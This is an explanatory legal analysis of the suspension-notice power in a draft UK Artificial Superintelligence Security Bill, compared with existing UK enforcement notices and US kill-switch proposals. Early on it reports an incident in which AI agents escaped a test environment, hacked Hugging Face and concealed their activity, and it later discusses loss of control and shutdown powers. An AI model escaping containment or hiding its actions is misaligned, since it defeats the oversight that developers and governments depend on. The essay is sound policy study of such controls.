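# Suspension notices for AI development: legal grounds, duration and the meaning of a material risk of contributing to artificial superintelligence

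## The bill and the wording of the suspension notice

A suspension notice is a government order that requires a named person (in the legal sense, which includes companies) to stop a specified activity in artificial intelligence (AI), or stop using specified computers, for a period. The power exists only in draft, most fully in clause 26 of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI wrote and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The government does not support the bill.

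Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is still hypothetical. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes it as AI with a greater intellectual capacity than humans. The bill instead defines it by its danger, as an AI system that could seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

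### Training, compute and frontier developers

Developers create the core of a modern AI model by training a neural network rather than writing code line by line. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values (parameters, or weights). In a training run, an algorithm adjusts these values as the network processes vast amounts of data. A witness before the House of Commons of Canada compared this to growing a model. The witness argued that because developers do not understand how the result works inside, they cannot design safety in from the start, as engineers do with other dangerous technologies. Developers discover much of what a model can do by testing it during or after training.

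Training takes compute, the capacity to perform calculations on chips built for AI work. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators are interested in compute because whoever owns, powers and rents out the chips can keep records. Under the bill, the Home Secretary could designate compute providers, who would have to register who receives compute from them, how much, and, as far as they know, for what purpose.

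A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable current AI models. The frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind sent representatives to a Commons hearing in October 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

Most product law takes effect when a company sells something or after somebody gets hurt. People who want a power to stop AI development think both moments may come too late, and they gained a concrete case in the summer of 2026. Rough recounts that, during an internal evaluation, agents running on an OpenAI model got out of their test environment, reached the internet, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal their activity. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that test. Release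 is also hard to undo. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises evidence MPs heard that developers cannot reliably recall some models once other people have copied them widely. The bill defines ASI in such a way that the police and the armed forces could not count on controlling it, so they could not be relied on to enforce a law that took effect only once such a system existed.

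That last argument depends on ASI being possible, and Rough reports a continuing dispute over whether it is and, if so, whether humans could control it. Stopping work also has an economic cost. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth, which the committee converts into an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those figures cover the use of AI across the whole economy, so they give little idea of what the country would lose if one laboratory halted one training run.

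### How the bill reached Parliament

People in Westminster were calling for a ban months before Sobel's bill. In a speech on 8 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026).

ControlAI put much the same programme into statutory language. According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI wrote the draft with support from parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and planned for sympathetic lawmakers to introduce it as a first step towards an international agreement. Clause 1 of its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* gives the Act three purposes: to prevent the development of ASI in the UK, to monitor and restrict its precursors (the resources, skills and research aims that lead towards it),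 and to make demonstrable progress towards a treaty.

Sobel used a procedure called the ten-minute rule. It gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for legislation they want, but few of the resulting bills become law. The law firm Pinsent Masons observed in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that private members' bills seldom pass because Parliament has so little time for them. On the day the bill was introduced, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that American lawmakers had a bill of their own, and linked both efforts to fears of systems escaping human control.

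The government refused the same day to back a ban, but said it was "exploring" targeted action, which could include narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers among the signatories, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others. The government still maintained that the bill was not the right approach.

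The bill's second reading, the stage at which MPs first debate the principle of a bill, was on the Commons list for 13 November 2026, but it is uncertain whether they reached it that day. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a backbench debate set for 19 November, secured by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, as the first in the Commons chamber on the regulation of advanced AI. This suggests that MPs had not debated a ban on superintelligence six days earlier, but only weakly, because Lake was also using the description to promote his debate.

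The text is similarly uncertain. An MP can introduce a ten-minute-rule bill with little more than a title and supply the clauses later, before second reading. ControlAI's draft was in circulation by May 2026, and any version that Parliament prints may differ from it. Stan quotes the introduced bill's purpose as prohibiting the "development, deployment and operation" of ASI systems, which matches the opening of the draft and suggests continuity. The draft contains cross-reference errors. Clause 20 sets the fine for an offence under "section 13(7)", but that subsection covers a minister's duty to review an assessment, and the offence is in subsection (9). Clause 18 refers to section 14(1), but clause 14 has no numbered subsections. A parliamentary printing would probably correct these errors, and the clause numbers could change as a result.

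### What clause 26 provides

Clause 26 has four subsections. Under subsection (1) the Secretary of State "may" give a person a suspension notice, so the power is discretionary: a minister who has the grounds for a notice can still decide against one. The minister must reasonably believe two things:

- that the person has contravened, is contravening or is likely to contravene the Act or regulations made under it; and
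- that if some activity continues, there will be "a material risk of contributing to the development of an ASI system".

The word "and" means that both conditions must be met. If a cloud company neglects its register of customers, it has contravened the Act, but the minister cannot suspend anything unless there is also a material risk. If a laboratory complies with every rule but its research alarms the government, clause 26 does not apply unless the minister reasonably believes that a contravention is likely. Otherwise, the government would have to use the emergency direction in clause 29, which does not require a breach. The draft does not define "material risk", although the second condition depends on it.

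Under subsection (2), a notice may order a person to cease a specified activity, such as a training run or a programme of experiments, or to cease using specified systems, equipment or "ASI precursor resources", a category that must include compute. An order to cease an activity would leave a company free to use its chips for other work, while an order against a named cluster of chips would idle that cluster for all purposes. A notice can only prohibit activity or use, since clause 26 gives the minister no power to make a company delete or redesign a model. To make a company keep its data and systems intact for investigators, the government needs a separate preservation notice under clause 27.

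Under subsection (3), the notice must specify the minister's grounds for giving it and the activity, systems, equipment or resources to which it relates. A bare instruction to "stop dangerous research" would not meet this requirement, because the recipient could not tell which research to stop.

Under subsection (4), the notice remains in effect until the Secretary of State withdraws it or the period stated in it runs out. The clause puts no upper limit on that period.

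"Secretary of State" in British statutes normally means any of the senior ministers who hold that title. Clause 36 limits the term to the Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing and domestic security, and so excludes the ministers for science and business. Clause 31 allows the Home Secretary to make regulations designating a public authority to exercise enforcement functions on the minister's behalf. Under the negative procedure, those regulations would stand unless either House voted them down, so a regulator could gain the power to suspend AI work without Parliament voting to approve it. The Home Secretary would remain responsible for what the authority did and could still issue notices directly.

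The drafters evidently expected notices to be issued quickly. Clause 34 would require the Home Secretary to prepare plans for several contingencies, including signs that someone, in the UK or abroad, is likely to develop an ASI system. The plans must provide for the "expedited issue" of suspension notices, and the government must rehearse the plans at least every six months.

Under clause 30, a person who fails to comply with a suspension notice without reasonable excuse commits an offence and faces up to two years' imprisonment, a fine or both. The same penalty applies to a recipient who withholds the practical assistance that clause 28 requires. Clause 22 treats an individual who is wholly or partly responsible for another person's offence as having committed it too, so an executive who kept a company's suspended training run going could go to prison. The individual has a narrow defence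 if they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known about the offence, and took all reasonable steps to avoid involvement. The clause joins these conditions with "and", so the defendant has to show all three.

The two-year penalty for ignoring a suspension notice looks mild beside the bill's other penalties, but it may understate the legal risk. Reckless development of ASI carries up to life imprisonment, and a court deciding whether somebody was reckless must consider any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk". It would be hard to argue that a suspension notice that set out its grounds was not a warning, so a developer who ignored one could strengthen the case for a charge of reckless development.

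### The offences behind the notice

The main offences are in Parts 2 and 3 of the draft. Clause 7 makes it a crime to develop an ASI system, or to facilitate its development, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Clause 9 covers intentionally deploying or operating one. Clause 14 prohibits intentional work on "precursor accelerants", which are research aims that would make ASI significantly more likely or feasible. The automation of AI research is the one aim that ministers must list. For all these offences, an individual faces up to life imprisonment and a company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For the Part 2 offences, the court must also order the forfeiture of relevant material, such as model weights and hardware. Clause 13 covers the lesser failing of neglecting precautions that ministers prescribe to keep dangerous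 skills from improving, and carries a fine that ministers would set by regulation. Clause 19 makes it an offence to hide or falsify information that the Act requires, with up to two years in prison. A provider that merely fails in its monitoring duties owes a civil penalty. Breaching any of these provisions, including the monitoring duties, could satisfy the first condition for a suspension notice.

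### The UK position at the end of 2026

Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, but it has not legislated for it. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to address illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by mid-October. The AI Security Institute, a state body founded in 2023, tests new models before and after release, but only with the developers' cooperation. As a result, regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block one that poses an unacceptable risk, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, said in September, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

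The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most substantial parliamentary proposal since then in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps, including weak controls on training and internal use before release, and a lack of powers "to restrict or halt deployment". According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services where nobody can control the risks.

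A power to pause training would do much of what a suspension notice does. The committee would give that power to a specialist regulator and leave ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept, whereas under ControlAI's draft the Home Secretary would decide whether to issue a notice, unless the minister delegates the decision. The committee's trigger is also broader, since training can be "high-risk" because of cyberattacks or biological weapons without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. Neither scheme would easily reach the main developers, because firms with headquarters in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and the committee describes them as beyond UK jurisdiction. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which by convention replies to such reports within two months.

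Burnham appeared on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. He warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The AI Security Institute had told him that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was not certain of this.

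Burnham's answer was mainly international. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wants other governments to agree to in a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency: AI that people can understand well enough to step in when it goes wrong, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. At home, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations.

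The Prime Minister announced no power to order a developer to stop. A year earlier, Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recorded a written question in the Lords about what powers ministers were considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the possibility "must be taken seriously" and pointed to existing rules. By the end of November 2026 the Prime Minister was describing a far more urgent danger, but he still relied on the developers themselves to cooperate.

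## Breach and danger as legal grounds for a halt

Clause 26 requires both a breach and a danger. A breach means that someone has broken a rule they could have read beforehand, while danger concerns what may happen next and can exist even when everyone has obeyed every rule. British officials already stop businesses by written notice on either ground, and one statute requires both. Comparison with those older powers shows that clause 26's breach requirement is much weaker than it first appears.

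### Three notices in existing UK law

Consumer law already uses the term "suspension notice". Under section 14 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, an enforcement authority, usually a council's trading standards service, can issue one to forbid a business to supply particular goods for up to six months. The authority needs reasonable grounds for suspecting that somebody has contravened a safety provision in relation to those goods, but it does not have to believe that the goods are dangerous. Safety regulations can require a manufacturer to run a certain test or print a certain warning, and a manufacturer who fails to do so has contravened them even if the goods are harmless.

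The remedies also depend on the breach. A trader can ask a magistrates' court to set the notice aside, but in England, Wales and Northern Ireland the court can do so only if it finds that there was no contravention. Evidence that the goods are harmless is not enough. The authority must compensate the trader for the loss if there was no contravention and the trader did nothing to bring the notice about.

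Section 13 of the same Act allows the Secretary of State to ban the supply of goods that the minister "considers are unsafe", even without a breach. Parliament thus gave local officers the question of breach, which they can often settle from test records and labels, and left the more open judgement about safety to a minister. Since 2005 the minister has not been able to use section 13 for risks that the General Product Safety Regulations cover.

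In workplaces, danger alone is a legal ground for a halt. Section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets an inspector serve a prohibition notice on anyone whose activities, in the inspector's opinion, involve or will involve a risk of serious personal injury. An inspector who sees a scaffold leaning over a pavement can stop the job at once without finding that the scaffold breaks any rule. If the inspector thinks it does break one, the notice must name the rule and give reasons. The notice holds until the employer has fixed what made the work dangerous.

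Section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies only to activities that health and safety law covers, but the Act's general duties extend to almost all work. Under section 18, the enforcing bodies include the Health and Safety Executive, local councils and, on nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Specialist regulators in the nuclear industry, where the technical judgements are hard and a mistake can be very serious, therefore already use a power that depends on danger alone.

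The *Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008* combines the two grounds. It allows ministers to give a regulator the power to serve stop notices. The regulator must reasonably believe both that an activity is causing, or presents a significant risk of causing, serious harm to human health, the environment or consumers' finances, and that it involves or is likely to involve an offence. Both conditions refer to "the activity as carried on by that person", so the same activity must meet both.

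In the Upper Tribunal case *FLtd v NE* (2017), much the same facts proved both conditions for a stop notice. Forager Limited, which picked wild plants for restaurants, had asked the conservation regulator Natural England in 2009 and 2012 for consent to harvest sea kale from protected shingle at Dungeness. Natural England refused, but Forager continued to harvest. In June 2014 its employees cut between five and ten leaves from each of about 50 plants on a single ridge. Natural England sent a final warning, received no assurance that the company would stop, and served a stop notice in April 2015, which Forager challenged. Cutting the plants was the harm, and deliberately damaging them on a site that the company knew to be protected was the offence. Both tribunals agreed that the conditions were met.

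The regulator, Natural England, did make one mistake, which was to write "N/A" where a stop notice must set out the steps that will bring it to an end. The Upper Tribunal held that this was an error but did not make the notice void, and it told the lower tribunal to specify the steps. A suspension notice under clause 26 would not have to set out any such steps.

| Notice | Trigger | Maximum length | Appeal | Compensation |
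|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension notice, section 14, *Consumer Protection Act 1987* | Reasonable grounds for suspecting a breach of a safety provision | Six months | Application to a magistrates' court, or the sheriff in Scotland, to set the notice aside | Due if there was no breach and the claimant was not at fault |
| Prohibition notice, section 22, *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* | Inspector's opinion that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury | None; lasts until the recipient remedies the danger | Employment tribunal | None under section 22 |
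| Stop notice, sections 46 to 48, *Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008* | Reasonable belief that one activity both threatens serious harm and involves, or is likely to involve, an offence | None; lasts until the regulator certifies that the recipient has taken the steps | Tribunal, on grounds that include errors of fact or law and unreasonableness | Ministers must provide for it, but can limit it to certain cases and losses |

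### What counts as a breach under clause 26

Clause 26 resembles the 2008 Act in requiring both grounds, but its breach condition is looser. Natural England had to identify an offence that ministers had listed as suitable for a stop notice. The Home Secretary could rely on a contravention of any provision of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Act or its regulations, including provisions whose breach is not a crime.

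ControlAI's draft counts anyone who "controls" compute in the UK as a resource provider, so the Home Secretary could designate a laboratory with its own cluster of AI chips as well as the cloud companies. The laboratory would then have to file regular returns under clause 12, giving its total capacity, the share that goes to each large recipient and any material change since the last return. If it filed one nine days late, it would ordinarily face a civil penalty under clause 21, which must be proportionate to the failure and does not apply if the laboratory has a reasonable excuse. Clause 26 has no such exception. If a flood at the laboratory's offices caused the delay, the laboratory would owe no penalty, but it would still have failed to comply with clause 12, and the Home Secretary could treat that failure as the breach under clause 26.

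The condition also sets no time limit on breaches. It covers a person who "has contravened" the Act, so a laboratory that filed one late return and then filed on time for five years would still meet it. The 2008 Act instead requires a regulator to believe that the activity involves an offence now or is likely to involve one.

Clause 26 also covers a person who "is likely to contravene" the Act. The sea kale case suggests how a court might apply these words. The first tribunal asked only whether further harvesting would be likely to involve an offence, and had no doubt that it would if the company repeated what it had done in June 2014. AI developers will seldom leave such a clear record. A laboratory would come close to doing so if it announced a date by which AI systems would run its research without human approval, because clause 14 forbids intentional work on automated AI research once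 ministers have listed it. The Home Secretary would have a much weaker case if the laboratory had only hired a few specialists in the subject.

The word "likely" does not limit how far ahead the Home Secretary can look. Clause 25, on inspections, is stricter. Unless a company is already subject to certain monitoring duties, the Home Secretary can send inspectors only on reasonable grounds to suspect that one of the main offences has happened, is happening or "is about to be committed". A contravention expected next year could therefore justify an order to stop work before it could justify an inspection. In practice the government would want the inspection first, since a minister needs evidence to form a reasonable belief.

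The two conditions of clause 26 also fit together badly when the work has not begun, because the danger must come from the "continuation" of an activity. A laboratory that plans its first training run next month has no run to continue. The 1974 Act, by contrast, expressly covers activities that are "likely to be carried on", and the 2008 Act has a separate subsection for them. Under clause 26 the Home Secretary would have to point to preparations already under way, such as collecting data or writing the training code, and show that continuing them carried a material risk. That might work against a large project after months of preparation, but it would be harder against a company that had only bought chips.

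For a frontier developer, the breach condition may add little. Work that carries a material risk of contributing to ASI already comes close to the clause 7 offence of reckless development. The offence also requires that the risk be "substantial", and that the developer failed to consider it properly or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not. Clause 8 makes the first requirement easier to prove by presuming a substantial risk where the developer's work has materially improved a precursor skill, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a laboratory's new model was much better at hacking than its last one, the Home Secretary could argue that the laboratory was likely to contravene clause 7 if it continued the work.

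The late return matters most for a careful laboratory. Such a laboratory has considered the risk, taken every prescribed precaution and behaved as a reasonable developer would, so clause 7 gives the Home Secretary little basis for acting against it. If its research still alarms the government, a clerical failure may be the only breach the government can cite. Such a laboratory also has the best claim to rely on having kept the important rules.

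### Whether the breach must create the danger

The second condition refers to "the continuation of any activity", so the activity need not be the one that broke the rule, or even be carried out by the person who broke it. The late return and the dangerous training run can therefore be unrelated.

The breach and the danger can also come from different companies. Suppose a cloud provider leaves a small university project off its register of customers. Another customer, which has broken no rule, is using the provider's chips for a training run that worries the government. The provider has breached clause 12, so on a literal reading the Home Secretary could order it to stop supplying chips for that run. The customer would lose the run without having received a notice. This could not happen under the 2008 Act, because both conditions must concern the same activity by the same person.

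A court might read a similar link into clause 26, and the best reason to do so is clause 29. Clause 29 lets the Home Secretary issue an emergency direction without a breach, but requires the minister to set out the evidence, consider whether the direction is proportionate and ask whether a milder measure would be enough. Clause 26 imposes none of these duties. If any slip in a company's records justified a suspension notice, the Home Secretary could sometimes avoid the safeguards of clause 29 by waiting for a slip. A judge might doubt that Parliament intended this. A second reason is that disobeying a notice can lead to prison, and courts tend to read penal provisions narrowly where the wording leaves real doubt.

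The wording leaves little doubt, however, and the drafters wrote a link between breach and danger into other clauses. Under clause 8, a failure to take prescribed precautions can establish recklessness only if the failure is "materially connected with the risk". Under clause 21, a civil penalty must take account of how far the failure could foreseeably contribute to the development of ASI. Courts often infer that drafters who included a limit in one place and omitted it in another did so deliberately. The inference is weaker here than for a polished statute, because the draft contains cross-reference errors, but it still points against requiring a link.

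There is also a practical reason not to require that the breach cause the risk. The government would use the compute returns to find out who could carry out a very large training run. A developer that left its biggest cluster out of a return would not create any danger by doing so, but it would make the danger much harder to see. A causation requirement would exclude this case, which is one of the best cases for a suspension notice. The law could avoid this problem by requiring only that the breach create the danger, conceal it or make it harder to assess. The hidden cluster would meet that test, but a return delayed by a flood probably would not.

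On the present wording, a court would probably not add even the looser link and would rely on general limits on ministers' powers, which might not help the laboratory much. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords held that a minister must use a statutory discretion to promote the purposes of the Act that confers it. That rule would stop a Home Secretary from using a late return to punish a company for criticising the government, but not from using it to halt a training run that he or she sincerely feared, because the first purpose in clause 1 is to prevent the development of ASI.

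The Human Rights Act 1998 gives a company rather more protection, since it prohibits disproportionate interference with the company's possessions. But a court assessing proportionality would weigh the cost of the halt against the danger, and a serious danger could justify the halt even if the breach were trivial. Most of the argument would then be about the second condition. Parliament could settle the matter by replacing "any activity" with words that tie the activity to the contravention.

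### Powers that need no breach

The Home Secretary can give an emergency direction under clause 29 on the ground of danger alone. The minister must reasonably believe that a precursor skill in an AI system has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to UK security, and that the direction is necessary to prevent, limit or reduce that risk. The recipient must be the person who develops or operates the system. A direction can order the recipient to stop or modify an activity, or to take other necessary and proportionate steps, and it lasts for up to six months before renewal.

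This would be useful after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers without human direction has demonstrated cybersecurity attack capability as clause 5 defines it. If a British developer had been running the test, the Home Secretary could have considered a direction immediately, without first working out which precaution the developer had missed.

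The emergency power in clause 29 depends on regulations, because a capability counts as a precursor skill only if regulations describe it. The bill requires ministers to list four skills (cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology) but sets no deadline. The Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, but the emergency power would have nothing to apply to until ministers made the regulations.

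Even with the list in place, an unfamiliar route to superintelligence could fall outside both clauses. A laboratory might discover a far more efficient way to train models that nobody has yet used to train anything large. No listed skill would have risen, so clause 29 would not apply. The discovery would not be on the list of precursor accelerants because nobody foresaw it, so clause 14 would not forbid the work. If the laboratory had thought hard about the risk and acted reasonably, it would not be reckless either. The Home Secretary could add the new method to the list and then argue that the laboratory was likely to contravene clause 14, but additions need a vote in both Houses. If the laboratory had filed a return late, the Home Secretary could act at once, even though the late return was unrelated to the discovery.

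Sobel has also proposed a cruder power. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes his amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which more than ten MPs from several parties supported. It would let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of UK data centres, as a last resort, during "AI security and operational emergencies". An emergency alone would justify a shutdown, even without a breach by the data centre or its customers. This would help if officials did not know which customer was responsible, but a shutdown could also affect many businesses that had nothing to do with the emergency. Burnham did not include this power among the measures he announced in November 2026.

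An order to shut down an AI system also assumes that somebody can do it. In written evidence on the same bill, the campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) pointed out that operators of essential services were not required to have a way of disabling their AI systems in place before a crisis began, or to keep a fallback. An operator whose AI system had been compromised might therefore keep it running because the alternative was a blackout. PauseAI UK considered this the most important weakness for MPs to examine. The same problem affects any power based on danger, because the official using it will usually not have time to wait for engineers to build an off switch.

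In the United States, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The *Washington Examiner*'s *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported penalties of up to $20 million per violation.

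Accounts differ on what would allow the department to act. According to Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it could act against an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that it could act after a covered incident, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials could act on a system's capabilities alone under the first account but would have to wait for an incident under the second, although a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Both accounts could be right if Lieu's office was describing the systems that the bill covers and TechRepublic was describing the events that allow an order.

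The other American proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets a higher threshold for a halt. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of such a model, even without a breach, after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

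The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving somebody otherwise unavailable help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Clause 26 also uses the word "material", but applies it to a contribution to a system that does not yet exist, whereas this definition ties it to numbers and recognisable events.

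The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, which would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, reports that a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

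The bill would also require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. An assessor who concluded that a developer's safeguards had failed in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on an online forum, argues that the FRONTIER Act would let the government learn about many incidents but act only on large ones. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, but that report alone would not justify an emergency order. The gap is real, but the commentary overstates it, because the Secretary would only need to find a risk of a large event. An escape from a test environment could be part of the evidence for that risk. However, an escape that caused little damage and revealed no wider threat might fall well short of the FRONTIER Act's threshold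 while still triggering the Kill Switch Act, on TechRepublic's account.

The bills also conflict. Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders as the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act would give an overlapping power to a different department, Homeland Security. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, developers would have an obvious argument against an order from that department.

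Both bills date from late July 2026. On 6 August, Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass his before the end of the year, according to his office in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The case for each ground

A breach requirement gives developers fair warning. A company that follows the rules can expect to be left alone, and investors in a long training run have some idea of what would stop it. A court can review a breach without settling the scientific argument about superintelligence, because facts such as the date on a return are usually easy to establish. Whether there was a breach is also a fair basis for deciding who pays when a halt turns out to be unnecessary, as the compensation rule in the Consumer Protection Act shows.

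Clause 26 loses much of this benefit by leaving out the link between breach and danger. A developer can learn from clause 12 that it must file returns on time, but not which of its projects a late return would put at risk of suspension. Supporters of the bill could reply that this is a useful deterrent, since a company doing risky research would have every reason to keep perfect records. But a company may not know that the government considers its research risky, particularly if the assessment draws on secret intelligence.

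A breach requirement also works only if someone has already written the right rule. Before making the regulations on precautions under clause 13, the Home Secretary must publish an assessment of the ways AI development could improve dangerous skills, how each precaution would help and why the precautions go no further than necessary. She or he must review it at least every six months. This process is sensible, but it can only deal with the routes officials have thought of. A model that complied with every regulation may still prove dangerous once trained.

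A danger ground deals with that case, and the 1974 Act shows that such a power can work. But a workplace inspector can see a leaning scaffold and knows how scaffolds injure people, and the employer can end the notice by fixing the scaffold. An official deciding whether a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk would have test results and perhaps some incidents to go on. An official deciding whether a line of research might contribute to ASI would have even less evidence, and would be more likely to stop harmless work by mistake.

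There is a good reason for clause 26 to require a breach when clause 29 does not. Evaluators can at least try to measure whether a listed skill has reached a threatening level, so the government can reasonably act on it without finding fault, for a limited period and with a duty to consider milder measures. A contribution to a future superintelligence is much more speculative, and requiring wrongdoing would protect developers from a minister's bad guess, but only if the wrongdoing has some bearing on the danger. Clause 26 as drafted does not require that connection. If two laboratories were doing identical research and only one had ever filed its paperwork late, the Home Secretary could use the clause to suspend that one but not the other.

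## The standard of reasonable belief

Under clause 26 the Home Secretary must "reasonably believe" that both conditions for a suspension notice hold. This standard determines how much evidence the Home Secretary needs and how closely a court can examine it afterwards. UK law has several such standards, which lawyers often rank by the strength of the evidence they require.

### Suspicion, belief and proof

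Reasonable suspicion is the lowest standard. In the Privy Council case *Hussien v Chong Fook Kam* (1970), Lord Devlin described suspicion as "I suspect but I cannot prove". A person who suspects something thinks it may be true, while a person who believes it thinks it is true. A shopkeeper who notices a gap on a shelf just after a customer leaves may reasonably suspect the customer of theft. If her camera shows the customer sliding a bottle under his coat, she can reasonably believe he stole it. She could still be wrong, since he may have put the bottle back before he reached the door.

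Civil courts decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, so they treat a fact as true if it is more likely than not. Some facts take more evidence to prove than others. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), Lord Hoffmann remarked in the House of Lords that it would take better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. By the same reasoning, it would take better evidence to show that a start-up with ten employees had trained the world's most capable model than that a frontier developer had. Criminal courts convict only if they are sure of guilt or, in the older phrase, if the prosecution has proved it beyond reasonable doubt.

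Reasonable belief is a higher standard than suspicion and a lower one than the balance of probabilities. A minister who believes something thinks it more likely than not, but a court reviewing that belief asks whether it was reasonable. Two people can study the same file and reasonably reach opposite beliefs, so a minister's belief can meet the standard even if a judge hearing the evidence afresh would have found the other way.

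ControlAI's draft uses most of the ladder:

| Standard | What the decision-maker needs | Use in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Grounds for thinking that something may be true | Inspection of a company that has no monitoring duties (clause 25) |
| Reasonable belief | An actual belief that something is true, with grounds that support it | Suspension notices and emergency directions (clauses 26 and 29) |
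| Balance of probabilities | Evidence that makes something more likely than not | None stated, though it is the usual standard for civil penalties such as those in clause 21 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Certainty of guilt | Conviction for any of the offences, including disobeying a notice |

Two provisions in ControlAI's text have lower thresholds than the table shows. A compute provider must report a customer if it "knows or suspects" that the customer is using its chips in connection with an offence, even if the suspicion is unreasonable. The Home Secretary can order a company to preserve data if they reasonably consider that the data "may be relevant" to an investigation.

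A prosecutor who charged somebody with ignoring a suspension notice would have to make the jury sure that the person had disobeyed it, but would not have to show that the minister's belief was correct. An executive could therefore go to prison for continuing a training run that was in fact harmless.

### An honest belief and good grounds

The standard requires that the minister actually holds the belief (the subjective part) and that there are grounds that would lead a reasonable person to hold it (the objective part). In 1941 the House of Lords, then the highest court, dropped the objective part in a case about detention without trial.

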